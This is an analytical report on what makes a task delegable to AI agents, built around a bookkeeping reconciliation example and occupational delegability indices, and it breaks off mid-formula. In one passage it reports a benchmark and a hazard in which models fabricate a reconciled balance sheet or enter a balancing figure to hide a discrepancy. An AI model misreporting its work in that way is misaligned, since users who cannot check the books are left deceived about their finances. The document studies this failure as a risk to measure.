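# Whether AI delegability depends on the task or on the system performing it

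## What it means to delegate a task to an AI system

Delegating a task to an AI system means handing it over and accepting the result without doing the work oneself. Delegability is the possibility of doing this. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, used the term for how much people want AI involved in a task. They asked people in the United States about 100 tasks, including cleaning one's house and breaking up with a partner, with four options ranging from no AI to full automation. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any of the tasks.

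That study measured preferences at a time when few people had a system they could hand such work to. Since 2025 the public has had access to AI agents, which run code, browse the web, operate a desktop and work for hours towards a goal. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), an index that rates occupational tasks, describes this change as a shift from asking whether a model can help with a task to asking whether a worker can hand it over.

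Some people answer that newer question by saying you can delegate bookkeeping, which makes delegability a feature of the task. Others say you can leave a certain agent alone for a day, which makes it a feature of the system. Before delegating, a careful office manager would probably want to know which books need doing, which agent would do them, and who would check the result.

### One reconciliation, three handovers

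A *task* has a goal and a standard by which someone accepts the result. For example, at the end of the month a bookkeeper compares a firm's bank statement with its ledger line by line and explains any differences, such as a cheque that has not cleared, a bank fee nobody recorded, or a payment somebody entered twice. The work is finished when every difference has an explanation.

Suppose the bookkeeper first tries a chatbot with no access to the accounts. The chatbot can explain the procedure, suggest what an odd entry might be, or write a spreadsheet formula. The bookkeeper still fetches the records, matches them and posts the corrections, and so has delegated very little of the task.

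Next she uses an agent with access to both the bank records and the ledger. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes such a system as one that plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person's input. In the guide's example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip runs into a rejected hotel charge, asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy, and then carries on. The bookkeeper's agent similarly pulls both sets of records, matches what it can, posts the missing bank fee and returns a short list of unmatched entries with an explanation for each. She has delegated the reconciliation to the agent, and she reads the list and compares the closing balances before accepting the work.

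A shop owner who cannot read a ledger and employs nobody who can might use the same agent, with the same access. If the agent reports a difference of zero, the owner cannot tell whether the books really agree or the agent entered a balancing figure to make them agree. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this hazard, using bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents generated for imaginary businesses. About a third of the bundles contained a planted contradiction that makes a valid balance sheet impossible. The correct response is to flag the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty, and a model fails if it fabricates a reconciled one.

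In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on delegation and outsourcing, Spinellis (2026) advises managers not to delegate tasks whose results they cannot evaluate. As a general rule, this is too strict. Few people would call the shop owner reckless for hiring an accountant whose work she cannot evaluate either, because a professional body has examined the accountant and an auditor or the tax office may check the books later. For the agent to deserve acceptance on similar terms, somebody would have to measure how often it gets reconciliations right.

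### The parts of a handover

The chatbot and the agent may contain the same trained network, which is the *model*. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. The model and harness together make up the *system*. Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and holds that its behaviour depends on all four working together. This report counts the tools as part of the harness and most of the environment as part of the *conditions*. The conditions are the instructions, the access, the time and money allowed, the checking, the standard the work must meet, and the identity of the *delegator*, who hands over the task and is responsible for the result.

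Access depends partly on the system and partly on the conditions. The connector that lets an agent query an accounting package is part of the agent's harness, and so part of the system, but permission to use it on this firm's books is a condition. Replacing the chatbot with the agent changed both the system and the conditions, whereas replacing the bookkeeper with the shop owner changed only the conditions.

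Writers disagree about how much a person hands over when delegating a task to an AI system. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of users' complaints about agents, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, along with considerable discretion over how to do it, because a short instruction never specifies every step. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also include the transfer of responsibility and accountability, since their definition has to cover people who receive tasks and chains of agents that pass tasks on. The narrower definition fits better when a person delegates to a present-day AI system. Spinellis points out that managers delegate execution and keep accountability. Likewise, a firm whose agent misstates its accounts must itself answer to the tax office.

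### Augmentation, exposure, adoption, autonomy and capability

The bookkeeper used the chatbot for *augmentation*, which falls short of delegation because she did the task herself, with help at each step. In *full delegation*, the system finishes the whole task, and the human only assigns it and accepts the result. In *partial delegation*, the system carries out substantial parts alone, but a human must perform at least one essential step or correct the work, as when the agent matches four hundred lines and the bookkeeper has to rule on three. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño base their four-level rating scale on these distinctions.

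*Exposure* is how far AI could speed up or otherwise affect a task, regardless of who performs it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's main point of comparison is a measure that counts a task as exposed when a language model, alone or with software built on it, would at least halve the time the task takes at equal quality. They give the radiology report as an example of a task with high exposure that nobody can fully delegate. A model can cut the time a radiologist spends writing the report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign it.

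They offer bank reconciliation as the opposite case, a task that one can delegate although AI barely speeds it up. They write that the model saved little time on reconciliation when it could only talk, whereas an agent with access to both systems completes the job. This example is weaker than it looks, because it compares the task's exposure to a chatbot with its delegability to an agent. If they had used an agent for both, reconciliation would also count as highly exposed, since an agent that does the whole job saves most of the bookkeeper's time. The radiology case doesn't have this problem, because a faster or more accurate model does not remove the need for the signature. Across whole occupations, the two authors find that their delegability scores nearly coincide with the older exposure scores, so the distinction matters most for single tasks.

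*Adoption* is what people and firms actually use AI for. It depends on prices, regulation and habit, so it doesn't establish whether a task is delegable. One firm may keep reconciling its accounts by hand because an AI agent costs more than a clerk, while another may let an agent close its books even though nobody has grounds for accepting the result.

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human approval or correction in a given use. Anthropic lets users set a permission for each kind of action (always allow, ask first, or block), so the same agent can have a lot of autonomy one day and almost none the next. The model, the user and the product all help determine how much autonomy an agent has. The shop owner's agent has more autonomy than the bookkeeper's, but the case for accepting its work is weaker.

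*Capability* is what a system can achieve on tasks in a test, and it is the notion that people most often confuse with delegability. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, set nine leading models 160 accounting tasks, reconciliations among them, inside ten simulated sets of company records. Experts in accounting wrote the marking criteria. The best model met 56.4 per cent of the criteria, which sounds like a useful if mediocre assistant. But with eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks entirely right every time, and the highest share that any model got entirely right at least once was 21.5 per cent. A more recent results page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, gives a top score of 71.5 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. The change in the task set rules out a direct comparison with the earlier figure. Mercor, the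 company behind the benchmark, still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks at the first try. (Mercor also sells task data, which gives it some interest in showing where models fall short.)

A bookkeeper who receives a reconciliation with most of the items right still has to find the wrong ones, and may have to repeat the work to do so. The average share of criteria met is therefore little help in judging whether she can hand the task over. She needs to know the system's *reliability*, which is how consistently it succeeds on the same or similar tasks. The figures are also evidence against the unqualified claim by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño that an agent with access completes a reconciliation end to end. Mercor's tasks are harder than a plain bank reconciliation, since the agents receive a short request with no list of files and no method, but 2.6 per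 cent is still far from dependable.

### Delegability as a relation

These distinctions fit a simple notation. Let *t* stand for a task, *s* for a system and *c* for a set of conditions. Then

D(*t*, *s*, *c*)

holds when, under conditions *c*, a delegator can hand *t* to *s* and has adequate grounds for accepting the result. For simplicity D is either true or false here, although one could give it three values for no delegation, partial delegation and full delegation. With the reconciliation as *t*, D is false for the chatbot under any conditions, because the chatbot cannot reach the accounts. For the agent it is true with the bookkeeper checking, on the assumption that the agent does the work well, and false with the shop owner accepting whatever comes back.

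Everyday claims about delegability arise when a speaker fixes two of D's three places (task, system and conditions) and forgets having done so. If the system and conditions are fixed, say as a current agent with full access and a competent reviewer, D separates the tasks one can delegate from those one cannot, as in "You can delegate bookkeeping." If the task and conditions are fixed, D distinguishes between systems, as when a firm tries three agents on last month's books and buys one. If the task and system are fixed, D distinguishes between conditions, as when an auditor asks what controls a firm needs before it lets its agent post entries.

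*The Delegation Divide* explicitly rates each task against a *reference technology*, the agents publicly available as of October 2026, and its raters assume that the agent has the goal and access. Under these conditions, a table of delegable tasks makes sense, but only until the technology changes. Most people who say that a task is or is not delegable don't specify the date of the technology they have in mind.

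### Three answers and what each predicts

Yoon (2026) argues in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a newsletter article from the software company PostHog, that how much you can delegate depends on the task and has "nothing to do with the model". For her, it depends on whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. She attributes the rival view, that better models can be trusted with more, to "some" people, whom she does not name. Still, that view is natural when each new generation of models completes work that the previous one could not.

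Other writers argue that delegability depends on both the task and the system. Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a framework for teams of people and AI systems that has not yet been tested in the field. In this framework, the boundary of safe delegation depends on the capability of the particular system, the risk of the task, the availability of qualified reviewers and the organisation. Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar position from contingency theory, a school of management research which holds that no single way of organising is best everywhere. They infer that the delegate's capability and the amount of oversight should match the task.

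In their strict forms the three answers make different predictions.

| Where delegability lies | New system, same task | New task, same system | New conditions, same task and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the task | No change | May change | No change |
| In the system | May change | No change | No change |
| In the combination | May change, depending on the task and conditions | May change, depending on the system and conditions | May change |

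The two examples contradict both one-sided answers in this strict form. When the bookkeeper replaced a chatbot with an agent, she could delegate a task that she could not delegate before. A hospital that replaces its model with a better one still needs the radiologist's signature, although the new model may well make other tasks delegable. Yoon's own advice also departs from the strict version of her answer. She recommends automated tests, restricted credentials and staged releases as ways to delegate more of a given task, and all of these change the conditions. She also expects that better models will be able to check more of the work that now needs human judgment, which means that delegability also depends on the model.

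A more modest view is harder to dismiss. Perhaps tasks differ in difficulty, systems differ in ability, conditions help or hinder, and the three simply add up:

D(*t*, *s*, *c*) holds when *a*(*s*) + *h*(*c*) ≥ *d*(*t*),

where *a* is the ability of the system, *h* the help that the conditions give and *d* the difficulty of the task. If this were right, all systems would find the same tasks hard. A better system would handle everything that a worse one handles and some more besides, and people could go on speaking of delegable tasks and trustworthy systems without much harm. The combination matters in a stronger sense if the order of tasks changes from one system to another, so that one agent is fit for reconciliations and unfit for payroll while a second agent is the reverse.

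There are early signs of such reversals in accounting. Mercor reports that even its top model fails tasks that lower-ranked models solve, though some of this must be luck, because the models' results vary so much between attempts. Tumpati and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they kept the same models and changed the harness. They replayed each model's journal entries through a separate ledger program, showed the model where its balance sheet did not match its entries, and allowed it one revision. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three families of models. The same feedback reduced smaller models' rate of correctly identifying planted contradictions by 13 to 52 points. The documents were synthetic and the models were not the strongest of their day, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to better systems. But the same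 change made these smaller models better at producing a balance sheet and worse at recognising when they should not produce one, and a single score for a system's ability cannot represent both effects.

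## Features of tasks that are said to decide delegability

If delegability depended only on the task, a firm could decide what to delegate by reading its job descriptions, without testing any particular agent. Lubars and Tan trace the hope for a list of delegable tasks to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues studied how to divide the work of air-traffic control between people and machines. Economists took up the question later, partly because a list of the tasks that machines can do is also a forecast of which jobs will change.

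Most of these lists concern automation, meaning whether a machine can do the work at all. Delegability also requires that the delegator have grounds for accepting the result. Still, nobody can delegate a task to a machine that cannot do it, so a reliable list would be very useful for judging delegability.

### Routine work and tacit knowledge

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. They likened the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. In their view, the modern computer also carried out stored instructions quickly and accurately, but far more cheaply. Whether a computer could take over a task therefore depended on whether somebody could write the instructions.

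For many tasks, nobody could spell out the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and that studying the theory of the motor car does not make anyone a driver. Economists call this *tacit knowledge*. Autor and colleagues gave the examples of steering a car through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. They classed record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly as routine, and medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people and truck driving as non-routine. They predicted that computers would replace workers in routine tasks, make people who diagnose, write and manage more productive, and change little for truck drivers and janitors.

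"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" combined official descriptions of American jobs with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998, and found that the shift away from routine work was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The link was weak in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. By 1998 the average worker's routine cognitive work had fallen from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the 1960 distribution, while non-routine work with other people had risen to the 62nd. Bookkeepers were among the workers whose calculating was taken over by computers. The paper estimated that its model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. For about three decades, whether a task was routine did predict whether people handed it to machines, and this is the best evidence that delegability depends on the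 task.

### Bottlenecks, data and easy tasks

Machine learning systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules of a task before automating it. Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), therefore looked for bottlenecks, the demands of a job that would still hold up automation, and named perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) then rated the tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, for their suitability for machine learning. According to the summary in Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), they found that most jobs contain some suitable tasks, few consist entirely of them, and firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit.

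Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), divided tasks into easy and hard ones. In an easy task, the link between action and result is simple and anyone can see whether the result is good. A hard task depends heavily on context and has no agreed measure of success for a system to learn from. He used the distinction to forecast a productivity gain of about 0.53 per cent over a decade. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (2026), object that his approach treats AI's capability as static.

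Schaal tried to build a list that would not go out of date in this way. He started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics, and badly at things people find effortless, such as moving around a cluttered room. One explanation is that evolution has had much longer to perfect movement and perception than algebra. If so, people should differ little in movement and perception but a great deal in more recent skills such as algebra.

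Schaal turned this into a score with four parts:

- performance variance (PV), or how much trained professionals differ at the task;
- tacit knowledge (TK), scored in reverse, so that a high score means the task needs little of it;
- data abundance (DA), or how many digital examples of the task exist;
- the algorithmic efficiency gap (AG), which scores highest where the human brain has the least advantage over neural networks.

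Three AI models rated about 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on each part, with 2 the most automatable. The score for an occupation is the weighted average over its tasks,

*E* = Σ *w* · ¼(*PV* + *TK* + *DA* + *AG*) / Σ *w*,

where *w* is 2 for the core tasks of the occupation and 1 for the rest. Management, science and engineering came out as the most automatable groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, and riggers and power-line repairers near the bottom.

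Tacit knowledge conflicted with the other three parts of the index. Occupations that have plenty of data and give the brain little advantage tended to need a lot of tacit knowledge. So the index ranks much managerial and scientific work among the most automatable, although that work depends on tacit knowledge, which marked the limit of automation in 2003.

Another problem with using the index to guide delegation is that it gives high scores to tasks with high variance in performance. One of Schaal's examples is developing trading strategies for financial markets, where the best traders do much better than the average. A firm choosing what to delegate would probably treat this variance as a warning. When even trained professionals get very different results, a plausible strategy may be a bad one, and the firm may find out only after losing money.

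The ratings also call for some caution. One of the three models returned usable scores for only about 60 per cent of tasks, and no people rated the tasks as a check. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in the instructions, such as debugging software, may have influenced the scores.

### What people want to hand over

Lubars and Tan proposed that four factors shape a person's decision to delegate a task to AI. Motivation covers how much the person enjoys the task, wants to master it and values the outcome. Difficulty covers the effort and expertise the task takes, the person's confidence in human ability to do it, and the creativity and social skill it requires, both of which come from Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. Risk covers who is accountable, how likely failure is and how much harm it would do. Trust covers whether the AI seems able to do the task, whether it seems to share the person's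 interests, and whether the person needs it to explain itself.

To test this, Lubars and Tan recruited survey respondents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task on these components and then chose a level of control: the human alone, the human leading with AI help, the AI leading with human help, or the AI alone. Half took a version of the survey about a task they would do themselves, and the other half took a version about a task they would ask somebody else to do. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 992 responses, about five for each task in each version.

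In Lubars and Tan's survey, respondents most often chose to have the human lead and the AI help. On a scale from 1 (human alone) to 4 (AI alone), diagnosing flu averaged 2.4, and explaining a cancer diagnosis and its treatment options to the patient averaged 1.4. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, while reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8, even though respondents saw more risk in the meeting. Lubars and Tan attribute the difference to motivation, since parents like reading to their children.

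Trust was the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate to AI. Belief in the AI's ability had a correlation of 0.52 with the preferred level of delegation when people imagined doing the task themselves, and 0.59 when they imagined asking somebody else. Belief that the AI would protect their interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. People preferred less delegation for tasks that demanded social skill or creativity, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.30. The need for an explanation made no measurable difference. Neither risk nor motivation had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests.

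The statement that best predicted preferences was "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task". This is awkward for the view that delegability lies in the task, because anyone who agrees with the statement is judging a task and a system together. The survey named no system, so respondents had to imagine one, and they may well have imagined different ones. They also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.06 for their own tasks and 0.17 for other people's.

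Even the study's highest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in preferences, and it may be inflated, because the same person rated the machine's ability and chose the level of control within the same five minutes. Lubars and Tan warn that they may have overstated the importance of trust. Each average is based on only five answers, so a comparison between two particular tasks is suggestive at most.

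In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) later asked American workers similar questions about tasks from their own jobs. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels, from H1, where the agent does the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task depends on the person throughout. Workers welcomed automation for nearly half of the tasks, especially repetitive ones of little value to them, and H3 was the preferred level in more occupations than any other. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

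These answers favor delegation more than those of 2019 did. Better systems may explain the difference, but so may the choice of tasks, since a worker asked about her own paperwork has more reason to welcome an agent than a parent asked about a child's bedtime. Either way, a worker may want to hand off a task that no agent does reliably.

### Checking, undoing, context and taste

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should inform the decision to delegate it. Five are familiar from project management: complexity, duration, cost, required resources, and legal or ethical constraints. Two more are criticality, meaning the severity of failure, and uncertainty about the inputs or the outcome. The remaining four describe more directly what happens when somebody else does the work.

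*Verifiability* is how much effort and money it takes to confirm that the result is right. A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so it hardly matters who wrote the proof. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so the delegator must either trust the researcher or put a lot of work into overseeing them. *Reversibility* is how far somebody can undo the effects of the task. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, and Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks.

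*Contextuality* is how much outside information the task needs, and how sensitive that information is. An agent can convert a list of dates to another format without knowing anything about the firm. Answering a longtime customer's complaint may require years of correspondence, including things the customer told the firm in confidence. *Subjectivity* is how much success depends on preference. Nobody can say in advance exactly what makes a logo compelling, so the client has to respond to drafts.

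These characteristics are closer to delegability than the economists' lists are, because they concern accepting a result as well as producing one. The two features Yoon relied on, verifiability and reversibility, are among them. But some of the eleven depend partly on the agent doing the work. Uncertainty includes the probability of success, which is higher for a good agent than for a poor one, and cost includes the price of running the system.

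### Where a task begins and ends

Tomašev and colleagues derive a rule they call contract-first decomposition from verifiability. Under this rule, a delegator should hand over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting the task until the available methods, such as automated tests, can check each piece.

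The rule would probably split the reconciliation into matching the entries and explaining those that remain. A program can confirm that two entries have the same amount and date, but not that an unexplained payment was a refund to a customer, since somebody may have to ring the customer to find out. The bookkeeper might therefore hand over the matching and keep the explanations. The same work, divided in the same way with the same agent, is partial delegation if the reconciliation is described as one task, and full delegation of one task and none of the other if it is described as two.

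Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga encountered the same problem in O\*NET, which lists "diagnose and repair heating systems" as a single task. Diagnosis takes judgement, but an engineer could do much of it from readings on a screen, while the repair takes less thought but must be done by hand. They therefore paired each task with the more detailed activities it involves, which turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. Counting the delegable tasks in each version of the list will give different answers, even though the work and the AI are the same.

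A defender of the task view can accept this and ask only that people describe tasks finely enough, but the splitting rule has no fixed stopping point. The delegator keeps dividing the task until the available means of verification can check each piece. If this year's tools can check only a report's arithmetic and next year's can check the whole report, next year's pieces will be larger. The boundaries of the task would then depend partly on the system and partly on the conditions, so they could hardly serve as an independent basis for saying what is delegable.

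Verified pieces also do not always make an acceptable whole. An agent might translate each chapter of a contract faithfully but use a different word for "supplier" in each one. Every chapter would pass its own check, but the contract would be unusable. In terms of the relation D, D(*t*₁, *s*, *c*) and D(*t*₂, *s*, *c*) can both hold for the two parts of a task while D(*t*, *s*, *c*) fails for the whole. A delegator who splits a task therefore has to add another task, checking that the parts fit together, which may be the hardest to verify.

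Splitting is the wrong remedy for some tasks. One can check that a logo uses the client's colours and is legible at small sizes, but no number of such checks will establish that it is compelling. Tomašev and colleagues suggest elsewhere that a person should specify the values in subjective tasks and give feedback on successive attempts, which seems a better answer, although the client then still does part of the work.

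### Which features survive a change of system

Some of these features give stronger support than others to the view that delegability depends on the task. One way to sort them is to ask which would change if a firm replaced its agent with a better one but kept the task and working conditions the same. If delegability depends only on the task, none of the features that decide it should change.

| Feature | After the replacement | Reason |
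|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effects | Same | Money sent to a fraudster is equally hard to recover, whichever agent sent it |
| Physical presence | Same | Somebody or something has to be at the burst pipe |
| Severity of failure | Same | A missed tumour does the patient the same harm |
| Dependence on taste | Same | The client still decides whether the logo is compelling |
| Need for context | Same, though access may differ | A better harness may fetch what the old one could not |
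| Ease of verification | May change | Some systems produce work that is easier to check, or can check work themselves |
| Routine or codifiable work | May stop mattering | The category refers to machines that follow programmed rules |
| Enough training data | May change | Some systems learn from fewer examples than others |
| Advantage of the brain | May change | It is a comparison between people and a kind of system |

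Schaal presents his index as independent of current capabilities, but the last two rows, which come from his list, depend partly on the system. Whether a task has enough digital examples depends on how the system learns as well as on how many examples exist. The algorithmic gap is a comparison between the brain and neural networks, and a different kind of network could narrow it.

People are no better at explaining how they drive than they were in 1966, but such tacit knowledge is now less of an obstacle to delegation because some systems can learn from examples what nobody can put into words. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) uses the Jacquard loom to illustrate an ordinary computer and Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to show how AI differs.

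In 2003, Autor and colleagues used city driving as one of two examples of what computers could not do. By March 2026, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid rides a week in over 15 cities. Its passengers delegate the whole task of driving.

People have also begun to delegate writing, and to a much cheaper machine. The 2003 list included complex communication among the tasks that computers could assist but not take over. Autor now teaches an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), who gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished in 17 minutes instead of 27 and received higher grades. A third of them said they had submitted the chatbot's first draft unedited, and the time that others spent editing did not improve their grades.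 These people had delegated the writing, although a low-stakes experiment can't show that they would have been right to do so at work.

Schaal reports that his scores correlate negatively with three indices from before large language models, including those of Frey and Osborne and of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Occupations that ranked high on the older indices tended to rank lower on his. If a new technology only let machines handle more difficult tasks, the order of occupations should have stayed much the same. The negative correlation therefore suggests that the technology changed which occupations are easier to automate. However, all of these scores are predictions about automation, not records of what people delegated, so one or more of them could simply be wrong.

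Autor and colleagues claimed only that certain tasks were beyond machines that follow programmed rules, and for those machines they were largely right. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and described the need for explicit instructions as a constraint "at present". This is a good defence of the paper, but it undermines the view that delegability lies in the task, because the list of tasks is true only if it specifies the kind of system.

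Another reply is that the task has changed. Autor and colleagues noted, citing Herbert Simon, that engineers can often automate a manual task that seems to need flexibility if they control the surroundings well enough. On this account, a driverless taxi that keeps to selected cities performs an easier task than the one Polanyi's driver mastered, and driving anywhere in any weather may still be beyond machines. There is probably some truth in this, but controlling the surroundings changes the conditions under which the task is done. If every such change creates a new task, no change of conditions could count against the task view, and the view would no longer predict anything.

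Those who hold that delegability depends on the task have a stronger case if they give up codifiability and rely on features that stay the same when the system changes. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga lend this some support by arguing that the physical and institutional barriers to AI fall much more slowly than the cognitive ones. But a need for physical presence rules out a chatbot and not a robot, and even an irreversible task can be made reversible by changing its conditions, as when a bank holds every payment for a day before releasing it.

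These features determine how much evidence a delegator needs. A shop owner should want a better record of correct work from an agent that pays suppliers than from one that drafts reminders, and this remains true when a new agent replaces the old one. Whether such a record exists depends on the particular agent and the books it has worked on.

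## Indices that score occupational tasks for delegability

Nobody has a record of agents' work on every task in an economy, so any figure for delegability across all jobs has to rely on judgement. For the Agent Delegability Index, introduced in *The Delegation Divide*, language models each read descriptions of a task and an agent, then rate how much of the task the agent could carry out. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also tested how much the ratings change with the model and the prompt. These tests help show whether the index measures something about the tasks, the agents, or the models doing the rating.

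### How the models rate a task

The index covers all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET. For each one, the prompt includes the occupation, the task and the reference technology, which is an agent available to the public in October 2026. This agent can work alone through software on work that takes a person several hours, but it has no body.

The rater chooses one of four levels. At L0, the agent can neither do nor noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task. L1 is augmentation, L2 is partial delegation and L3 is full delegation. To reach L3, the agent, given only the goal and access, must meet a standard that a competent worker would accept. If a person has to review and correct the work before using it, the task stays at L2.

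The rater also estimates what percentage of the working time an agent could take over and how many minutes a competent person needs for the task. The rater then marks any of four barriers that apply. The physical barrier applies when somebody has to be present or handle something. The accountability barrier applies when a law, a licence or professional liability requires a human to do or sign the work. The trust barrier covers in-person trust, care and persuasion, and the access barrier covers systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

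Raters are supposed to judge only technical feasibility and ignore what employers do and what the law allows. In principle, a task that needs a human signature can therefore reach L3 with the accountability barrier marked. L3 also assumes that the agent has access, so a high score for an office job means that an agent could do much of the work if somebody first connected it to the firm's systems.

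L3 does not specify a success rate. One agent might reconcile a set of accounts correctly 99% of the time and another 60%, and a rater could reasonably say that both "can" do it. The index therefore records an opinion about capability under favourable conditions, and the required reliability depends on the rater's idea of what a competent worker would accept.

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each rated every task, one task at a time. In a pilot, ratings made in batches of 25 had agreed poorly with ratings made singly. The two models chose different levels for 32.5 per cent of tasks, and those tasks received the lower level. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The final ratings put 25.9 per cent of tasks at L0,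 24.1 per cent at L1, 47.6 per cent at L2 and 2.4 per cent at L3.

### From tasks to occupations and countries

To score an occupation, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give each of its tasks a weight. They multiply two ratings from O\*NET's surveys of workers: importance, from 1 to 5, and frequency, from 1 (yearly or less) to 7 (hourly or more). They then rescale the products so that the weights *w* within an occupation add up to 1. Three scores follow:

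ADI = Σ *w* · [level ≥ 2]

ADI3 = Σ *w* · [level = 3]

ADIs = Σ *w* · *share* / 100

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if false. *Share* is the percentage of the task's working time that an agent could take over. A hypothetical clerk with three tasks shows how the scores differ.

| Task | Weight | Level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing late payments | 0.5 | L2 | 40% |
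| Entering invoices | 0.3 | L3 | 90% |
| Negotiating with suppliers in person | 0.2 | L1 | 10% |

Two of the tasks reach L2 or above, so ADI = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80. Only the invoices reach L3, so ADI3 = 0.30. The share-based score is

ADIs = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.49.

The clerk's job is 80, 30 or 49 per cent delegable, depending on the formula. Chasing late payments adds its full weight of 0.5 to the 80 per cent score, even though the agent could take over less than half of the time the task takes.

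Real occupations can also have the same ADI score but different ADI3 scores. Accounting associate professionals, a group that includes bookkeepers, score 100 per cent on ADI, 35.5 per cent on ADI3 and 73.3 per cent on ADIs. Payroll clerks also score 100 per cent on ADI, but only 16.1 per cent on ADI3. A firm that looked only at the main score, ADI, would think it could delegate the two jobs equally.

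O\*NET describes American jobs, so the two researchers matched its occupations to 433 of the 436 groups in the international classification that most countries use. They then averaged the scores for each of 146 countries, weighting each occupation by the number of people who work in it. Most countries publish employment only for broad groups of occupations, so the researchers assumed that the mix of jobs within each broad group matched American statistics in high-income countries and a Colombian household survey in the rest.

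### What the index reports

Across the 146 countries, the average ADI is 35.2 per cent and the average ADI3 is 2.5 per cent. By these ratings, agents can do substantial parts of much of the world's work but can finish very little of it alone.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño loosely describe the 35.2 per cent as a share of "task time". The figure includes the whole weight of every task that reaches L2, however little of it the agent could do. The weights also don't measure hours. A task that people do hourly gets at most seven times the weight of an equally important one that they do yearly, although it may well take up hundreds of times as much of the year. The share-based average, 29.5 per cent, is closer to a share of time but uses the same weights. It also includes small savings on tasks at L0 and L1, so it is not simply the part of the 35.2 per cent that an agent could do.

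The barriers differ sharply between office work and manual work. For each major group, the table gives the ADI, the barriers that stand out, and the share of task weight to which raters attached each barrier. A task can have several barriers.

| Occupation group | ADI | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | Access 74.0%, trust 51.6%, accountability 35.5% |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | Access 64–74%, trust 18.0%, accountability 10.8% |
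| Professionals | 69.9% | Access 64.2%, trust 50.2%, accountability 44.8% |
| Technicians | 64.4% | Access 64–74%, accountability 40.0% |
| Service and sales workers | 39.6% | Physical 72.2%, trust 43.8% |
| Machine operators | 18.4% | Physical 86.0% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 17.4% | Physical 90.3% |
| Craft workers | 17.4% | Physical 88.2% |
| Elementary occupations | 12.3% | Physical 94.1% |

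Managers have the highest ADI but very little work at L3, because the raters usually left the decision to a person. Clerical workers have by far the most work at L3. Their tasks are mostly digital and seldom need a signature or a personal relationship.

Full delegation is also most likely for tasks of a certain length. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño fitted a curve in which the log-odds that a task is at L3 equal a constant plus

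0.87 · ln *m* − 0.18 · (ln *m*)²,

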